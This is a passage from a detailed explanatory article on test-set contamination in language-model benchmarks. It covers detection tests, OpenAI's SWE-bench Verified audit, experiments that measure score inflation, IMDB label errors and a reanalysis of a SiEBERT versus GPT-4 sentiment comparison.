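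They then tested four public models, including the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, on eight benchmarks. The strongest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on a set of school science questions, which they treat as borderline because they tested so many combinations of model and benchmark. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reports more contamination, with p-values below 0.001 on four datasets for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Google's Gemma. One of the four, XQuAD, keeps questions about the same passage together. A model could assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen the file, because a question is easier to predict after another on the same topic.

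IMDB has the same weakness. In the Hugging Face copy, the negative reviews come before the positive ones and neighbouring reviews are often about the same film, so the test's guarantee against false positives doesn't hold. The test also can't detect that a model was trained on the reviews from their original web pages, where they appear in a different order.

### Adding a second review to the prompt

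Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a newer method, CoDeC, which tests how much a model can still learn from a dataset. For IMDB the steps would be as follows:

1. Compute the average log-probability of a review's tokens.
2. Put another randomly chosen IMDB review in front of it and compute the average again, for the first review only.
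3. Repeat for many reviews. The score is the percentage whose average went down.

An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps a model because it shows the style and format of what comes next. A model trained on the dataset has already learned both, and the researchers argue that the extra text then mostly disturbs what it has memorised.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data. It separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for the zlib ratio and 78.5% for Min-K%. These figures are for whole datasets, which are easier to classify than the single texts in Fu and colleagues' experiments. Zawalski and colleagues consider CoDeC scores above 80% a warning sign, scores below 60% no evidence of contamination, and scores in between ambiguous.

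The seen and unseen datasets in this comparison also differed in kind. The seen datasets included Wikipedia, GitHub and scientific papers, while the unseen ones included recent benchmarks, a company chat log and three newly digitised books. The same design flaw invalidated earlier results on membership inference. Zawalski and colleagues avoided it in a second experiment, in which they fine-tuned four models on datasets that included previously unseen ones. In each case, the score for the dataset used in fine-tuning rose above 90%.

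A high score can mean that a model knows a type of text well, even if it has never seen the dataset. Among the datasets counted as unseen, where the highest score was about 60%, an Amazon review collection published in 2023 scored near the top. Zawalski and colleagues attribute this to the many product reviews in web corpora. The collection also contains reviews from long before 2023, so the models may have read some of them.

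For the same reason, CoDeC can detect paraphrased benchmarks like the one in Soofi S's training data. But it can have trouble distinguishing one split from another. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its CoDeC score was also high on the MMLU questions they had left out. A model trained only on the IMDB training split might therefore look contaminated on the test split too. CoDeC did distinguish the splits of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it gave a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 a score of 100% on the training split and 27% on the test split. The model's developers had deliberately trained on the training split and removed questions that overlapped with the test split.

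CoDeC also fails on some chat models. It gave OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B a contamination score above 99% on every dataset, because the model is so heavily tuned for conversation that it tends to end the text and begin a reply.

### When the tests disagree

Samuel and colleagues ran five tests on the same models and datasets, IMDB included. Four were versions of guided completion, the quiz, Min-K% and the item-order test. The fifth, their own, shows the model one item and asks which of four others comes next in the dataset. For Meta's Llama 3 and the IMDB test split, the results were:

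| Test | Result | Sign of exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Guided completion, matches | 0 of 10 | No |
| Guided completion, shared wording | p = 0.01 | Yes |
| Quiz with four options | 41% correct (chance: 25%) | Weak |
| Which item comes next | 86% correct (chance: 25%) | Yes |
| Item-order test | p = 0.21 | No |

Min-K% also gave a score, but there is no agreed threshold for interpreting it. Samuel and colleagues conclude that IMDB may be contaminated for Llama 3, GPT-4 and Claude 3, largely because of the "which item comes next" test. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because if the right answer is often another review of the same film, a model can find it without remembering anything.

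Across all the models and datasets studied, the strongest correlation between any two tests was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some disagreement is natural because the tests measure different things, but a researcher could still reach almost any conclusion about a dataset by choosing which test to use.

They also tried the tests on models they had contaminated themselves, by fine-tuning Llama 2 on varying shares of six benchmarks. They rewrote the original answers as step-by-step solutions, as developers often do when they prepare instruction data. After training on the whole MMLU test set, the model's quiz score rose only from 29% to 33%. After training on a quarter of the GSM8K training split, its score on that split fell from 60% to 37%. Min-K% dropped from 7.72 to 5.94 on a training split when half of it was used for fine-tuning, and almost as much, from 7.72 to 5.99, on the corresponding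 test split, which was not used at all. Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz did much better in their own experiment, so the tests may depend heavily on how closely the training data follows the benchmark's wording. All of them might miss instruction tuning on rewritten IMDB reviews.

### What a negative result rules out

A clean result on guided completion means that the model failed to reproduce a handful of items. Studies that Fu and colleagues reviewed found that a model usually has to be trained on a text repeatedly before it can reproduce it, and that larger models and longer prompts make reproduction more likely. A model trained on a test review only once or twice would normally get a clean result.

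Such a result should change a researcher's estimate only a little. If she thinks it 80% likely that GPT-4 trained on the IMDB test split, and that the ten-review test would detect this 40% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.20), or about 71%. Her starting estimate could reasonably be high, because Stanford distributes the two IMDB splits in one download and GPT-4 could recite a review from the training split.

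A negative result from the item-order test is stronger evidence than one from membership inference, because Oren and colleagues measured what the test misses. They conclude that most of the benchmarks are unlikely to appear more than two to ten times in the training data of the models they tested, though this applies only to copies in the published order. A negative result from membership inference is almost no evidence that a text was absent from the pretraining data, since the method does barely better than chance on texts known to be there.

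Fu and colleagues note that a model can score higher on a benchmark by learning its general patterns, without memorising any of its items. Even a perfect test for memorised items, run on the IMDB test split, would therefore miss task contamination from the training split.

### OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark

Positive results can be much more convincing. One example is a February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks drawn from real bug reports in public Python projects. A model passes a task if its fix satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter with a particular name that the task description didn't clearly ask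 for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly when the project had added it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the correct fix and had 15 turns per task to try to get details from each model. One judge model rated how much the answers revealed, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given the details away. Staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

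All three models reproduced details of some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced wording from the description and the fix itself, including the correct line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a fix had changed and quoted a programmer's comment word for word.
- GPT-5.2 saw a short snippet of a description and produced what OpenAI calls the exact fix.

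The GPT-5.2 example is the least persuasive. A competent programmer could guess most of the two-line fix from the snippet, which included the requirement that the program not query the database when the username is missing. Line numbers and a programmer's comment are much harder to guess. GPT-5.2 also put the lines in a slightly different place from the original.

OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, mostly hidden tests that rejected correct solutions. Such flaws increase the advantage of having seen the tasks, because a model that remembers the original fix can meet a requirement missing from the description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases.

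OpenAI has no access to the training data of Claude or Gemini, so its audit shows that outsiders can sometimes establish that a model has seen a test set. The audit succeeded partly because code fixes, unlike the label on a film review, contain arbitrary details that a model can only know from memory. The published account gives examples but no count of how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, and no estimate of how many points the exposure added to each model's score.

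## How much does having seen the data raise a score?

Researchers measure how many points exposure adds to a score by contaminating models on purpose. In the simplest design, they train one model on a corpus that includes the test items and another on the same corpus without them. The difference between the two scores is the inflation. They can use less compute by training a single model on half of the test set and comparing its accuracy on the two halves.

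Training from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use models much smaller than commercial LLMs. The measured inflation ranges from nothing to more than 50 percentage points. It depends mostly on whether the labels came with the text, how often they appeared in training, and how much other text the model trained on afterwards.

### Remembering a label and using it

A model may have memorised a test label without using it when it takes the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, measure the two things separately:

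1. They take a sample of Wikipedia and add labelled examples from a benchmark, namely the training examples and half of the test examples. An added line looks like "I love it! 1", where 1 is the label.
2. They pretrain BERT on the mixture. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, so it sometimes has to fill in a hidden label.
3. Before any fine-tuning, they hide the labels of all the test examples and let the model fill them in. The difference in accuracy between the half it saw and the half it did not see is "memorisation".
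4. They fine-tune the model on the training examples in the usual way and test it. The difference in accuracy between the two halves is now "exploitation", which is a measure of inflation.

The main experiment combined 60 million tokens of Wikipedia with SST-5, a five-label version of the SST-2 film-review snippets. When the corpus contained 200 copies of each labelled example, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40.

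With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than one point. The model could often fill in the right label when prompted for it, but the classifier built from it gained almost nothing. Evidence that a model has memorised labels therefore does not by itself show that its score is inflated.

Magar and Schwartz also tried SST-2 and SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. With 100 copies and little Wikipedia text, exploitation was 2 to 6 points for BERT-base, and it shrank as they added more text. For BERT-large, it grew as they added text, reaching 2 to 4 points.

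Fewer copies had smaller effects. When the researchers continued training the published BERT model on a mixture with 10 copies of SST-5, exploitation was 2.1 points, and with 50 copies it was 7.7. Five passes over the 10-copy mixture gave 6.9 points, so the effect depends on how many times the model is trained on an example, whether the repeats come from copies in the corpus or from extra passes over it.

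BERT is usually the specialised model in comparisons with LLMs, so these results show that the specialised model's score can be inflated too. But the models in the experiment were unusually weak, and a weak model makes more mistakes that a remembered label could correct. After fine-tuning, the experiment's BERT-base got 72% to 77% of the unseen SST-2 snippets right, compared with 87% for the published BERT-base fine-tuned on the same small sample.

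### More copies and larger models

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of four sizes from scratch and inserted questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, with their correct answers at random places in the training data. They inserted some questions 4 times and others up to 144 times, and left out 10,000. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a computing budget between model size and training text.

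| Parameters | Accuracy on unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the test questions in the training data added 6 points to the smallest model's score and almost 16 to the largest model's. A single copy added one or two points in preliminary runs, which was within the margin of error, so Bordt and colleagues left that condition out. Memorising the answers did not make the models better at new questions. A heavily contaminated model got 42.2% of the unseen questions right, and a clean one got 41.9%.

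Contamination has had larger effects on translation scores, even with fewer copies of the test data. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 325 billion tokens. Before training, they dropped the roughly 10% of test examples that were already in this corpus, then added 1, 10 or 100 copies of the remaining test sentences with their translations. The contamination raised BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference translation, by up to about 9 points for the smaller model and up to 30 for the larger one.

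Test sentences with good translations are also useful training material, so some of the gain could have been real improvement. To check, Kocyigit and colleagues tested the same models on sentences they had not added to the corpus, taken from the following year's translation contest. The average gain on the contaminated sentences was up to 26 points larger than on the new ones, so most of it was inflation.

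The model also had to know something about the language for contamination to raise its score much. For Yoruba, Wolof and Achinese, which the researchers had not deliberately included in the training data, even 100 copies changed the score by less than one point. Any current LLM can easily read English film reviews, so this limit does little to protect a sentiment benchmark. However, remembering a sentiment label only helps if the model would otherwise have got the answer wrong, whereas a remembered translation improves a whole sentence of output.

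In both experiments, contamination raised larger models' scores more when the amount of training text was fixed. Commercial LLMs have far more than 8 billion parameters, but they also train on much more text.

### Forgetting over a long training run

Many developers now train on far more than the Chinchilla amount of 20 tokens per parameter. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times that amount. Bordt and colleagues found that the additional text can erase the effect of contamination. When questions appeared 12 times in the training data of their smallest model, its score was inflated by 18 points after training on twice the Chinchilla amount, but by too little to measure after training on 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

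In a second experiment, they inserted all the copies early in training. After training on clean text for another five times the Chinchilla amount, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and also found substantial forgetting, but the effect of 144 repetitions remained statistically significant.

The same thing happened in a larger model. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained version of OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and trained it on four copies of each of four benchmarks. Its accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued with ordinary text for 13% of the remaining training steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared. About 2 points of inflation remained on two of the benchmarks, and they detected none on the other two.

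Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common setting that makes training shrink every parameter slightly at each step. An update made at step s keeps only a fraction w of its original weight by step t:

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ) × (1 − γₛ₊₂λ) × … × (1 − γₜλ)

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay. If γλ were constant at 0.00003, an update would keep about 5% of its weight after 100,000 steps. Forgetting in the experiments was faster than this formula predicts. Bordt and colleagues applied the formula to the settings of large models and estimate that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, and OLMo-7B the first 40%.

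Benchmark reviews may be harder to forget than this suggests. Both in this study and in Kocyigit and colleagues' translation experiments, copies spread over the whole training run had a stronger effect than copies concentrated at one point. Copies from web pages would normally be spread out. Forgetting also depended on new text. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, some inflation remained.

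Another advantage of labelled reviews that developers add on purpose is that they often enter during instruction tuning or late in pretraining, when little training is left to erase their effect. Kocyigit and colleagues found that late exposure inflated scores more than early exposure. Magar and Schwartz found the reverse: early exposure added up to 17 points and late exposure added none. But their learning rate was falling towards zero, so late examples had little influence. When they kept the rate constant, late exposure had more effect.

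### Learning the task or learning the answers

Training on test items can teach a model the task as well as the answers. Palavalli and colleagues separated the two effects by dividing each dataset into three equal parts: one for fine-tuning, one for testing, and one of further labelled examples from the same source, which they call "in-domain" data. They gave GPT-2 Large extra pretraining on either the in-domain part or the test part, then fine-tuned it as usual.

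| Dataset and measure | Fine-tuning only | With in-domain data | With test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, summaries of chats (ROUGE-L) | 25.8 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| SQuAD, reading comprehension (% exact answers) | 41.8 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Children's Book Test (% exact answers) | 19.4 | 44.2 | 52.1 |

Training on the SQuAD test set raised the model's score by 11.6 points. In-domain examples alone produced 10.7 of those points, so training on any similar examples would have helped almost as much. On the Children's Book Test, which consists of questions about passages from books, about 8 points came from having seen the test items themselves.

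The format of the SQuAD test data also affected the score. When the researchers removed the passages and kept only the questions and answers, the score fell to 38.8%, below that of a model with no extra pretraining. This may be because the model had been trained to answer without a passage and was then tested with one.

None of these was a classification task. If sentiment classification behaves like SQuAD, an LLM trained on IMDB's labelled training split would get most of the gain it would have got from seeing the test split, and its score would still be a reasonable forecast of its performance on new film reviews.

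### Test reviews without their labels

Text-only contamination is the hardest kind for a developer to avoid, since the reviews are on ordinary web pages. Jiang and colleagues tested its effect on sentiment analysis by training GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters, from scratch on three versions of a corpus. Average accuracy over three training runs was 48.3% with no added test data, 54.9% with the SST-2 snippets added, and 51.0% with the snippets added alongside a prompt and the correct label.

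The models were too weak to support the apparent finding that text alone helped more than text with labels. Positive snippets made up 55.8% of the test set, so a program that always answered "positive" would have beaten all three models. Across the ten prompts listed in the paper's appendix, the clean model scored between 43.0% and 44.5%, close to the 44.2% it would get by always answering "negative". The added data may only have changed which answer the model gave more often. The appendix figures also reverse the order of the two contaminated models, averaging 49.8% for text alone and 52.0% for text with labels.

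In the same study, including the answers made more difference on SQuAD. The clean model scored 9.1, the model trained on the text scored 9.8, and the model trained on both the text and the answers scored 11.5. Additional copies raised scores at first, but scores began to fall at around ten copies, and with 20 they were sometimes below the clean model's. Bordt and colleagues found no such decline with up to 144 copies, so the decline may be specific to Jiang and colleagues' setup.

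The best evidence on classification comes from Dubey (2024), in *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*. For each of 25 classification tasks, Dubey repeatedly drew a test sample, a small labelled training sample and a sample of extra unlabelled texts, and then trained BERT and GPT-2 in three ways:

- fine-tuning on the labelled sample only
- extra pretraining on the unlabelled texts, then fine-tuning
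- extra pretraining on the test texts without their labels, then fine-tuning

The difference between the first two methods measures the benefit of pretraining on similar texts, which averaged 2.2 to 6.3 points depending on the model and the sample sizes. The difference between the last two measures the additional benefit of pretraining on the test texts themselves. It averaged between −0.39 and +0.48 points, with no consistent direction. The average effect was smaller than one point on every task, and doubling the amount of extra pretraining made no difference.

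Dubey then repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B, this time without fine-tuning. The model read the test texts together with an instruction that listed the possible labels, and was then tested zero-shot. It scored no higher than it did after reading other texts with the same instruction.

Dubey evaluated 81,000 fine-tuned versions of BERT and GPT-2, and the large number of repetitions was important. In a reanalysis that used only one draw per task, there was about an even chance of finding a positive or negative effect that wasn't there, so a small experiment on text-only contamination could easily mislead.

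In this study, the item-order test gave a p-value of 0.015 on AG News for a model that had read the test texts without their labels. That would normally count as evidence of contamination, but the model's accuracy was not detectably inflated. A positive result on IMDB therefore doesn't establish that the score is inflated.

Kocyigit and colleagues found something similar in translation. When they added only the source sentences to the training data, the models improved about as much on the new test set as on the contaminated one. Neither study covers the case of a commercial LLM whose original pretraining would have included the reviews. Dubey added the texts after pretraining, in samples of at most 500, and some of them may already have been in Mistral 7B's training data. Still, the results suggest that training on IMDB test reviews without their ratings raises a score little more than training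 on other film reviews would.

### Paraphrased test items

The experiments so far mostly used exact copies, which developers can search for and remove. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) study training examples that have the same content as a test item but different wording. They call these examples semantic duplicates, and training on them "soft contamination". For example, one task in MBPP, a set of short programming problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contained a function that does exactly this, with different code and variable names.

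To find such cases, the researchers used a model to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared the test items with all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data. An LLM then judged whether the closest matches posed the same task or supplied the method needed to solve it. The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 76% of the problems in a benchmark from the programming contest site CodeForces.

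The researchers ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found, including the 13-word search from GPT-3 and the 50-character search from GPT-4. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The training examples included step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5.

- On MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Exact copies and paraphrases worked equally well.
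- On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, exact copies added 11.5 points on the half the model had seen and 6.5 on the other half.
- On MBPP, exact copies helped more with the tasks the model had seen, while paraphrases helped more with the rest.

Accuracy rose on unseen items but mostly not on other benchmarks meant to test similar abilities, so Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the models had learned something specific to each benchmark. This evidence is weaker for MuSR, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark to begin with. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates barely changed the MuSR score, which suggests that familiarity with the topic was not enough to raise it.

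These experiments used far more duplicates than a normal corpus contains. The researchers estimate the natural rate at 4 in 10,000 training examples. At that rate, paraphrases still raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. But their search found no duplicates of MuSR itself in Olmo 3's data, so the estimate presumably reflects duplicates of the coding benchmarks.

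It is unclear how far this applies to sentiment. Reasoning puzzles from one benchmark often share a hidden structure that a model can learn from a few solved examples. Film reviews have less in common, and LLMs already classify most of them correctly. Having seen paraphrased IMDB reviews with their labels would probably raise a model's score by less than 10 points, but none of these experiments measured this.

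### Comparing clean and contaminated items

Retraining a large commercial model with one benchmark removed from its training data would cost too much, so developers usually estimate score inflation from the finished model. They search the training data for each test item, then label the items they find "contaminated" and the rest "clean". If the model does much better on the contaminated items, they conclude that exposure raised its score.

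Estimates vary widely. For GPT-3, OpenAI found large differences on some datasets and negligible ones on others. Meta estimated that contamination may have raised Llama 3's scores on two tests of common sense, by up to 14 points on HellaSwag and 8 on PiQA. For GPT-4, OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

Finding no effect from contamination is weak evidence that there was none, as Jiang and colleagues showed with a model they had contaminated themselves. They divided SQuAD into groups using the definitions from Meta's Llama 2 report. The contaminated model scored 9.9 on the clean items and 10.2 on the most contaminated ones, so a developer comparing the two would have seen almost no sign of inflation. But an uncontaminated model scored only 9.1 and 9.2 on the same groups, which means contamination had raised the scores on both, by 0.8 and 1.0 points.

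The method failed here because the model had trained on the "clean" items too. A developer whose search missed reformatted or paraphrased copies would have the same problem. The choice of threshold is another difficulty. Jiang and colleagues found that small changes to it moved many items from one group to another. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* therefore uses a method, ConTAM, that tries several thresholds.

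Even a perfect search for test items in the training data might not show how much exposure raised a score. If seeing some items also helps a model with others, as Spiesberger and colleagues found for MuSR, its scores on seen and unseen items can be the same even though both are 20 points too high. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, since reviews that many websites have copied might be unusually clear or well written, and a model could do better on them without having memorised anything.

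IMDB is a particularly poor fit for this method. The training and test reviews come in one download, so a model that trained on a copy has probably seen nearly every test review. That would leave hardly any clean reviews to compare with, and most of those that seemed clean would be contaminated ones the search had missed.

### How much room a sentiment score leaves

Inflation in sentiment analysis is limited because models are already accurate. Suppose that a model would get a share a of the test reviews right without exposure, and that it remembers and uses the correct labels for a randomly chosen share r. It gets all of the remembered reviews right, and its usual share of the rest:

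score = r + (1 − r) × a

inflation = r × (1 − a)

The table applies this to three accuracies. The first is roughly the accuracy of Bordt and colleagues' largest model on unseen questions. The other two are the IMDB scores of GPT-4 and RoBERTa-Large in Sun and colleagues' comparison, treated here as if they were not inflated.

| Accuracy without exposure | Inflation if the model remembers 10% of labels | 50% of labels | All labels |
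|---|---|---|---|
| 52.1% | 4.8 points | 24.0 points | 47.9 points |
| 88.5% | 1.2 points | 5.8 points | 11.5 points |
| 95.9% | 0.4 points | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |

A competent sentiment classifier therefore cannot gain 30 points, as happened in translation. But the gaps between good classifiers are also small. A classifier that scores 95.9% would gain half a point from memorising the labels of one review in eight, which could reverse the order of two closely matched models.

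Wrong labels in the test set provide a rough check on very high scores. A model that classifies every review correctly, but has never been trained on the test labels, should be marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. If 3% of the labels were wrong, it would score 97%. A higher score would suggest that a model had learned some of the wrong labels from the test set.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the label error rates of ten datasets. For IMDB, they used a classifier to flag 1,310 of the 25,000 test reviews as possibly mislabelled, then showed each flagged review to five paid workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. This gave 725 errors, or 2.9% of the test set, which implies an accuracy ceiling of 97.1%.

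That ceiling is softer than it looks. At least three workers agreed on the opposite label for only 173 of the 725 reviews. For the other 552 there was no majority, usually a sign that the review was mixed or the workers were careless. A perfect reader would match some of those labels by luck:

| Treatment of the 552 unclear reviews | Reviews missed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The reader misses all of them | 725 | 97.1% |
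| The reader matches half of the labels | 449 | 98.2% |
| The reader matches all of the labels | 173 | 99.3% |

The true ceiling could also be lower than any of these, because Northcutt and colleagues checked only the flagged reviews and would have missed errors in the others. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) repeated the check with a new procedure. Agreement between workers, on a standard scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.13 to 0.46. The number of IMDB reviews without a majority fell by 35%, so some of the original uncertainty came from the workers rather than the reviews.

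Northcutt and colleagues estimated an error rate of 3.9% for Amazon reviews, based on a check of 1,000 flagged reviews. That doesn't give a ceiling for Amazon polarity, because they used a different set of nearly 10 million reviews labelled as one, three or five stars. Amazon polarity leaves out three-star reviews.

A score above the IMDB ceiling can also have causes other than memorised labels. In 2019, Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported an accuracy of 97.42% for a simple classifier, higher than any large pretrained model had achieved. Dubey recounts that other researchers objected that its developers had trained part of it on the text of the test reviews. The score was inflated by a mistake in the evaluation procedure rather than by contamination. *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited* (2022) identified the mistake and corrected the figure to 93.68%.

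A model can also learn to predict wrong labels it hasn't seen, if the errors follow a pattern. For example, some reviewers complain at length and still give a film seven stars out of ten. A model fine-tuned on IMDB's training split might learn that such reviews count as positive, even though most readers would call them negative. On image datasets, Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models reproduced the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones.

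The 173 clearly mislabelled reviews allow a more sensitive test for contamination than the overall score. A model that judges 95% of them correctly would agree with the wrong label on only about nine. If an LLM agreed with the wrong label on 100, and a model known to be uncontaminated agreed on far fewer, the most likely explanation would be that the LLM had memorised the labels. This test could reveal contamination in a model whose overall accuracy was well below 97%.

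## Why does contamination distort a comparison between a language model and a specialised model?

A comparison rests on the difference between two scores, so exposure distorts it only when it raises one score more than the other. Take the gap to be the LLM's accuracy minus the specialised model's. Each observed score is the score without exposure plus the model's inflation, and subtracting one from the other gives

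observed gap = true gap + (LLM's inflation − specialised model's inflation)

The error cancels only if contamination inflates the language model's and the specialised model's scores by the same amount. Otherwise, the comparison favours the model whose score is inflated more.

### How a one-point lead can reverse

Suppose that an LLM would label 94% of new reviews correctly and a specialised model 95%. The LLM has been exposed to 30% of the test reviews and gets 99% of those right. Its score on the whole test is

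0.30 × 99% + 0.70 × 94% = 95.5%

This inflates the LLM's score by 1.5 points, so the LLM now appears to lead by half a point. The table also includes the cases in which the specialised model has the same exposure, again with 99% accuracy on the exposed reviews.

| Exposed model | LLM | Specialised model | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94.0% | 95.0% | −1.0 |
| LLM only | 95.5% | 95.0% | +0.5 |
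| Specialised model only | 94.0% | 96.2% | −2.2 |
| Both | 95.5% | 96.2% | −0.7 |

Even equal exposure doesn't produce equal inflation. In the last row the LLM gains 1.5 points and the specialised model 1.2, because the weaker model had more mistakes to correct. If both models reach the same accuracy on a share r of exposed reviews, then

observed gap = (1 − r) × true gap

so the comparison would still rank the models correctly but understate the difference between them.

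In practice, language models and specialised models are rarely exposed to test data in the same way. An LLM may have been trained on a test review once or twice during pretraining, and later training may have erased most of the effect. A specialised model with the review in its fine-tuning set was trained on it with its label, usually several times, at the very end of training. A test review in a fine-tuning set can therefore distort results more than one in a web corpus, although a developer can check a fine-tuning set much more easily.

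If only the LLM was exposed to the test data and it still loses, it would probably lose by more on new reviews, so contamination doesn't undermine the result. A win by the more heavily exposed model is doubtful, because the exposure may explain it.

### SiEBERT and GPT-4 on sixteen datasets

Most comparisons offer no way to estimate either inflation. *Sentiment Analysis in the Age of Generative AI* (Krugmann and Hartmann, 2024) comes closer to doing so because it tested the same models on old reviews and on a newer set. The specialised model was SiEBERT, a version of RoBERTa-Large fine-tuned to label English text as positive or negative, and the LLMs were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, all tested zero-shot.

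The test covered 3,120 texts from 16 datasets of reviews and tweets, with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. Judging from the published scores, each dataset supplied 200 texts, except one set of tweets that supplied 120. SiEBERT averaged 95.8% and GPT-4 93.1%, and SiEBERT scored higher on 13 of the 16 datasets. Part of any such gap has causes other than exposure. For example, the LLMs sometimes answered "neutral", which SiEBERT cannot do, and Krugmann and Hartmann counted those answers as wrong. GPT-4 gave that answer for only 0.3% of the texts, but GPT-3.5 gave it for 2.7%.

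Krugmann and Hartmann were concerned that the LLMs might have trained on the older datasets, so they included a set of Amazon headphone reviews from 2022. These are the results beside those for the older Amazon electronics reviews:

| Model | Electronics (older) | Headphones (2022) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiEBERT | 100% | 93.0% | −7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 93.5% | −1.0 |
| Llama 2 | 95.5% | 93.5% | −2.0 |
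| GPT-3.5 | 90.5% | 88.5% | −2.0 |

The new reviews were a precaution against contamination in the LLMs, but the score of the specialised model, SiEBERT, fell furthest. Krugmann and Hartmann write that SiEBERT kept its high accuracy on these reviews, which they take as evidence that it generalises. It did about as well as GPT-4 on them, which gives their reading some support. But a reader who saw only the electronics result would have expected SiEBERT to beat GPT-4 by more than five points.

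A method from economics, difference-in-differences, turns this into an estimate. The gap between GPT-4 and SiEBERT was −5.5 points on electronics and +0.5 on headphones. Assume that neither model had seen the headphone reviews, and that the true gap is the same for both products. Subtracting the second gap from the first then removes the true gap and leaves only the inflation on the electronics reviews:

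GPT-4's inflation − SiEBERT's inflation = −5.5 − 0.5 = −6.0

By this estimate, exposure raised SiEBERT's electronics score by six points more than GPT-4's. The calculation allows for headphone reviews being harder in general, since that would lower both scores. The small drops for the three LLMs suggest that the headphone reviews are slightly harder, but not seven points harder.

The assumption that the true gap is constant is less secure. Across the 16 datasets, the observed gap ranged from −14.0 points on one set of political tweets to +2.5 on Rotten Tomatoes snippets. Exposure may explain some of that range, but the models probably also have different strengths. If GPT-4 is better than SiEBERT at the kind of English in the headphone reviews, the method would wrongly count that advantage as inflation.

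### What 200 reviews can show

Each of these scores is itself an estimate from a small sample. For a score p measured on n reviews, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 200) ≈ 1.8 points

for SiEBERT on headphones. SiEBERT's accuracy on reviews of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 97%. GPT-4's half-point lead comes from a single review: it got 187 right and SiEBERT 186.

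The six-point estimate is more uncertain than a single score because it combines four scores. Its standard error depends on how often the two models misclassified the same headphone review, which Krugmann and Hartmann don't report. GPT-4 misclassified 13 of these reviews and SiEBERT 14. The standard error is about 3.1 points if their errors never overlapped and about 1.7 if they overlapped as much as possible. With the larger standard error, the data are compatible with any excess inflation between roughly 0 and 12 points.

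The choice of electronics also makes the estimated excess inflation larger, because electronics and DVDs had the largest gaps of the older Amazon datasets. The average gap across all six datasets was −2.7 points, and using that average lowers the estimate to 3.2 points, with a standard error of up to 2.7. Testing a few thousand new reviews would give a more reliable answer than any further analysis of these 200.

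### Was SiEBERT trained on its test reviews?

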